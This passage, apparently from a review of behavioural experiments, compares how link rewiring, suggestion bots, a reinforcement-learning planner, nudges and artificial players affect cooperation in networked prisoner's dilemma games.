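With the original payoffs, cooperation stayed between 80% and 100% for most of the game if players could change partners at least every three rounds. It collapsed near the end, finishing as low as on fixed graphs. In equilibrium, everyone would have defected in all 12 rounds. The collapse suggests that much of the cooperation depended on players expecting further rounds.

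Players rarely punished defectors by cutting links. Only 10% of their link changes were deletions, and when they could change links after every round, cooperators accepted about 40% of defectors' link proposals. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the payoffs. Players could make only a limited number of changes, and a cooperator gained 4 points by linking to another cooperator but saved only 1 by dropping a defector. The network therefore became dense, and cooperators who met a few defectors late in the game started defecting instead of cutting their links to them.

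With the modified payoffs, dropping a defector saved a cooperator 5 points. Deletions rose to 22% of changes, and in seven of nine games more than 90% of players cooperated in 9 of the 12 rounds, even though defection was still the best choice in every round. A planner may therefore be able to change the incentive to keep a defector as a partner, even without being able to alter the incentive to defect.

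The equilibrium prediction does better in some other games. In *Network formation with privately profitable but socially costly activity* (Cabrales, Pomares and colleagues, 2026), players chose their links and how many outside projects to take on. Each project was profitable for the player but costly for each linked partner. In equilibrium, players take on more projects and form fewer links than would be best for the group. Differences between versions of the experiment mostly went in the direction the theory predicted. But players tended to avoid extreme choices, even when those were the equilibrium, so a planner could not have relied on the theory to predict exact choices.

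### Bots that suggest link changes

In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), simple computer programs, or bots, gave players extra chances to change their links. In 64 groups of 16, 1,024 people played the game with 5 and 10 cents for 30 rounds without knowing when it would end. In every round, a random 5% of pairs got a chance to make or break a link.

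In most groups, each person also had one bot as a neighbour. In three versions, the bots always cooperated and offered their neighbour one further change per round, which the neighbour could refuse. These versions differed only in which changes the bots offered.

| Bots' offer | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A link change chosen at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
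| A new link to a cooperator ("engaged") | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Cutting a link to a defector ("disengaged") | 60.4% | 79.4% |

The random bots are the best comparison because all three versions of the bots increased the chances to rewire by the same amount, from 5% to about 16% of pairs. Cooperation stopped declining with the random bots, but it rose only with the disengaged bots. Each version had just eight groups, and the groups with disengaged bots happened to start with the lowest cooperation. Even so, the trend in cooperation was significantly better with the disengaged bots than with every alternative.

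Two other versions tested bots that influenced people only by their own behaviour. Some always cooperated, and others played tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying their human neighbour's previous choice. Neither type materially changed the decline. The disengaged bots worked even when people knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them.

Shirado and Christakis found that people were more likely to cooperate if they had more cooperating neighbours, but less likely if they had more neighbours in total. Losing a defecting neighbour therefore encourages cooperation, because it reduces the total without reducing the number of cooperating neighbours. The engaged bots offered defectors links to cooperators, so many cooperators gained defecting neighbours, which discourages cooperation.

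A single bot could also raise cooperation. Eight more groups each had one bot with five links, which cut its link to any neighbour who defected and linked to a cooperator instead. The bot then suggested that its cooperating neighbours drop defectors or, if they had none to drop, link to another cooperator. By the later rounds, more than half of its interventions were suggestions to link to another cooperator. Shirado and Christakis describe these as the engaged strategy that had failed before, but the new links joined cooperators to each other, while many of the engaged bots' links had joined defectors to cooperators.

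### A planner trained by reinforcement learning

McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a planner that sees the whole graph and every player's latest choice, whereas the bots knew only their own part of the network. After each round, the planner recommends links to make or break, and the players can accept or refuse.

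Training took millions of rounds, too many to play with people, so the researchers trained the planner on simulated players. Each simulated player cooperated with a probability that depended on how many neighbours it had and on the number and share of them who cooperated. The researchers fitted these players to the behaviour of people in the comparison groups. The method therefore required only that people respond to their neighbours roughly as earlier participants had, not that they play best responses.

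The main experiment involved 768 people in 48 groups of 16. They played 15 rounds for real money without knowing how many there would be. On average, 69.5% cooperated at the start.

| Planner | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None (static network) | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations for 30% of pairs | 13 | 57.0% |
| Clustering of cooperators | 11 | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 13 | 77.7% |

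The clustering planner followed a fixed rule. It first separated cooperators from defectors, then linked cooperators to each other, and also recommended some changes at random. Cooperation declined under this rule, though more slowly than on static networks. Cooperation rose only under the trained planner, and the difference from each alternative was statistically significant.

The trained planner's recommendations depended on what the two players had just done.

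| Pair | Chance of recommending a link if they had none | Chance of recommending a cut if they had one |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 99% | 3% |
| A cooperator and a defector | 58% | 50% |
| Two defectors | 0% | 100% |

It sent the average defector 1.4 recommendations per round to link with cooperators in the first four rounds, and 0.9 per round in the last four. It also became more likely to recommend cutting links between cooperators and defectors as the game went on.

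These recommendations produced core-periphery graphs, which have a densely linked centre surrounded by players with few links. Cooperators made up 96.7% of the core, and defectors 61.2% of the periphery. Defectors typically had a few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators. *Speaking of Opinions* (2026) notes that networks with changing links often drift towards this shape even without a planner. But the gap in number of links between cooperators and defectors was significantly larger under the trained planner than in any comparison group.

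A graph of this kind also earns the players more money. Each of a cooperator's links adds 5 cents a round to the group's total, since the neighbour receives 10 cents and the cooperator pays 5. A defector's links add nothing unless the neighbour cooperates. The planner's reward in training depended partly on the players' capital, so giving cooperators many links could raise that reward.

McKee and colleagues then tested a simple rule, the "encouragement" planner, which used only the two players' latest choices and the round number. For example, it recommended cutting a mixed link with a probability of 4.8% in the first round and 72.2% in the last. In 14 new groups, it increased cooperation about as much as the trained planner did. People can therefore use the strategy without the neural network, although the rule might not have been found without it.

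McKee and colleagues also tested whether the trained planner succeeded just because its graphs had many links. In 12 groups, a planner created a similar number of links without considering anyone's choices, and cooperation declined. In another 13, a planner tried to link as many players as possible, and cooperation fell even faster than on static networks. Extra links helped only when the planner considered who was cooperating.

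### Isolate defectors or surround them with cooperators?

The results of the two studies seem to conflict. In the 2020 study, separating people from defectors raised cooperation, but linking defectors to cooperators did not. In the 2023 study, the clustering rule did only moderately well, and the best planner linked many defectors to cooperators. Zhu (2026), in *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions*, attributes the difference to individual variation, arguing that the trained planner could use players' past behaviour to choose suitable pairs.

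That explanation does not fit the follow-up test. The encouragement planner's only information about individuals was their latest choice, yet it matched the trained planner. The trained planner also received only the latest choices and the graph.

Differences between the strategies could explain the results. The engaged bots of 2020 only offered new links, and they did so throughout the game. The trained planner also cut about half the mixed links it found, and it surrounded cooperators with other cooperators. Linking a defector to a cooperator who has two cooperating neighbours lowers the share of neighbours who cooperate from 100% to 67%, but if the cooperator has nine, the share falls only to 90%.

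The strategies also differed in whether they separated defectors from each other. The disengaged bots of 2020 gave everyone, including defectors, a chance to drop their links to defectors. The trained planner almost always recommended breaking links between defectors, while the clustering planner of 2023 did not try to break them. Both strategies that raised cooperation, the disengaged bots and the trained planner, therefore moved defectors away from other defectors, and this may matter more than whether the planner punishes or encourages them. Nobody has yet tested the two in the same experiment. Their final cooperation rates of 79.4% and 77.7% are not directly comparable, because the games had different lengths, starting rates and opportunities to rewire.

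The two strategies also created different incentives. With the disengaged bots, cooperators gradually came to earn more than defectors because they had more cooperating neighbours. A cooperator with six cooperating neighbours earns 60 − 30 = 30 cents a round, while a defector with two earns 20. The cooperator could still earn 60 cents by defecting in that round, but might then lose those neighbours.

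Under the trained planner, defectors always earned at least as much on average as cooperators, so money cannot fully explain why so many people cooperated. McKee and colleagues suggest that a sense of fairness or a wish to conform also contributed, but they did not measure either. If those motives are weaker outside the laboratory or when more money is at stake, the planner's strategy may not work as well.

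Zhu's results on decision time could help a planner decide whom to approach. Among 1,462 participants in an earlier experiment, when a defector took about 2.7 times as long to decide, the odds of cooperating in the next round were 44% higher. When a cooperator took that much longer, the odds of cooperating again were 24% lower. Slow defectors may therefore be the easiest to persuade to cooperate, but they were also less willing than fast ones to accept new links. Nobody has tested a planner that uses this information.

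### Suggestions that outlast the planner

In *Nudging cooperation among agents in an experimental social network*, Jensen, Busch and colleagues (2023) stopped making suggestions after five rounds, whereas Shirado and Christakis's bots and McKee and colleagues' planner made them throughout the game. They studied 100 students in four groups of 25. In each round, every student had a question that exactly one other student could answer, and earned 10 units for finding out who that was. Sending an inquiry and replying to one each cost 1 unit.

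In a single round, a reply costs money and earns nothing, so nobody would reply. Without replies, inquiries would be useless, so nobody would send them. Yet the students replied to more than 80% of the inquiries they could usefully answer.

In two of the groups, stars on the screen marked six suggested contacts for each student during the first five rounds. According to the instructions, everyone would find their expert if they all followed the suggestions and helped each other. After 51 rounds, students in these groups had earned averages of 39 and 40 units, compared with 18 and 23 in the groups without suggestions. When the stars disappeared, the share of inquiries going to suggested people fell from over 90% to about half and stayed there. The business meetings in Nanchang also led to contacts that lasted after the organisers withdrew.

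Jensen and colleagues attribute the increase in profits to the number of messages rather than to the suggested graph, as students in the nudged groups sent about a third more inquiries. Suggested links earned slightly less per message than links that students found themselves, because many joined pairs who both contacted each other and so learned the same thing twice. The experiment also had only two groups of each kind, and students in a group influence each other, so chance differences between groups could account for some of the gap in profits.

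### Experiments with artificial players

Researchers can test far more graphs with artificial players than with people. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 32 agents to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma on 300 random graphs of three types. Each agent learned from its own payoffs and could see its opponent's previous action. Mutual defection was more common on graphs with more links and shorter paths between agents. Where each pair of agents was linked with probability above 0.2, most runs ended with everyone defecting.

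Letting agents choose their partners increased mutual cooperation. Telling them who their opponent was could reduce it, because defectors learned which agents always cooperated and then exploited them. When agents could see identities and only one past action, less than 30% of interactions ended in mutual cooperation. When they could see five or ten past actions, more than 50% did, and showing identities no longer made a significant difference. Recognising partners helped in Gonzalez and colleagues' model, but those agents wanted to match each other's choices and had nothing to gain from exploiting each other.

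In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) had small language models play the game with 5 and 10 cents. Eight agents played 16 rounds and could change some of their links. The table shows how often each model cooperated when all eight agents used that model.

| Model | Small-world graph | Scale-free graph | Random graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 100% | 100% | 100% |
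| Llama3 | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Phi3 | 32% | 40% | 43% |
| Gemma3 | 19% | 47% | 76% |

Fardnia and colleagues attribute the higher cooperation of Phi3 and Gemma3 to the random graph's structure, but the graphs also had different numbers of links. In their experiment with mixed models, agents started with an average of 6.25 neighbours on the small-world graph, 3.5 on the scale-free graph and 2.5 on the random graph. Cooperating cost 5 cents per neighbour, so it was cheapest on the random graph. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare graphs with equal numbers of links, as Suri and Watts did with people.

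Across the experiments, agents cooperated 65% of the time with neutral instructions, 89% when told to maximise their own wealth and 93% when told to maximise society's. An agent maximising its wealth in a single round would always defect. The agents may have expected later rewards for cooperating, or they may have misjudged the game. A planner trained on simulated players like these could learn to exploit quirks that people do not share, so there is good reason to fit the simulation to human choices first, as McKee and colleagues did.
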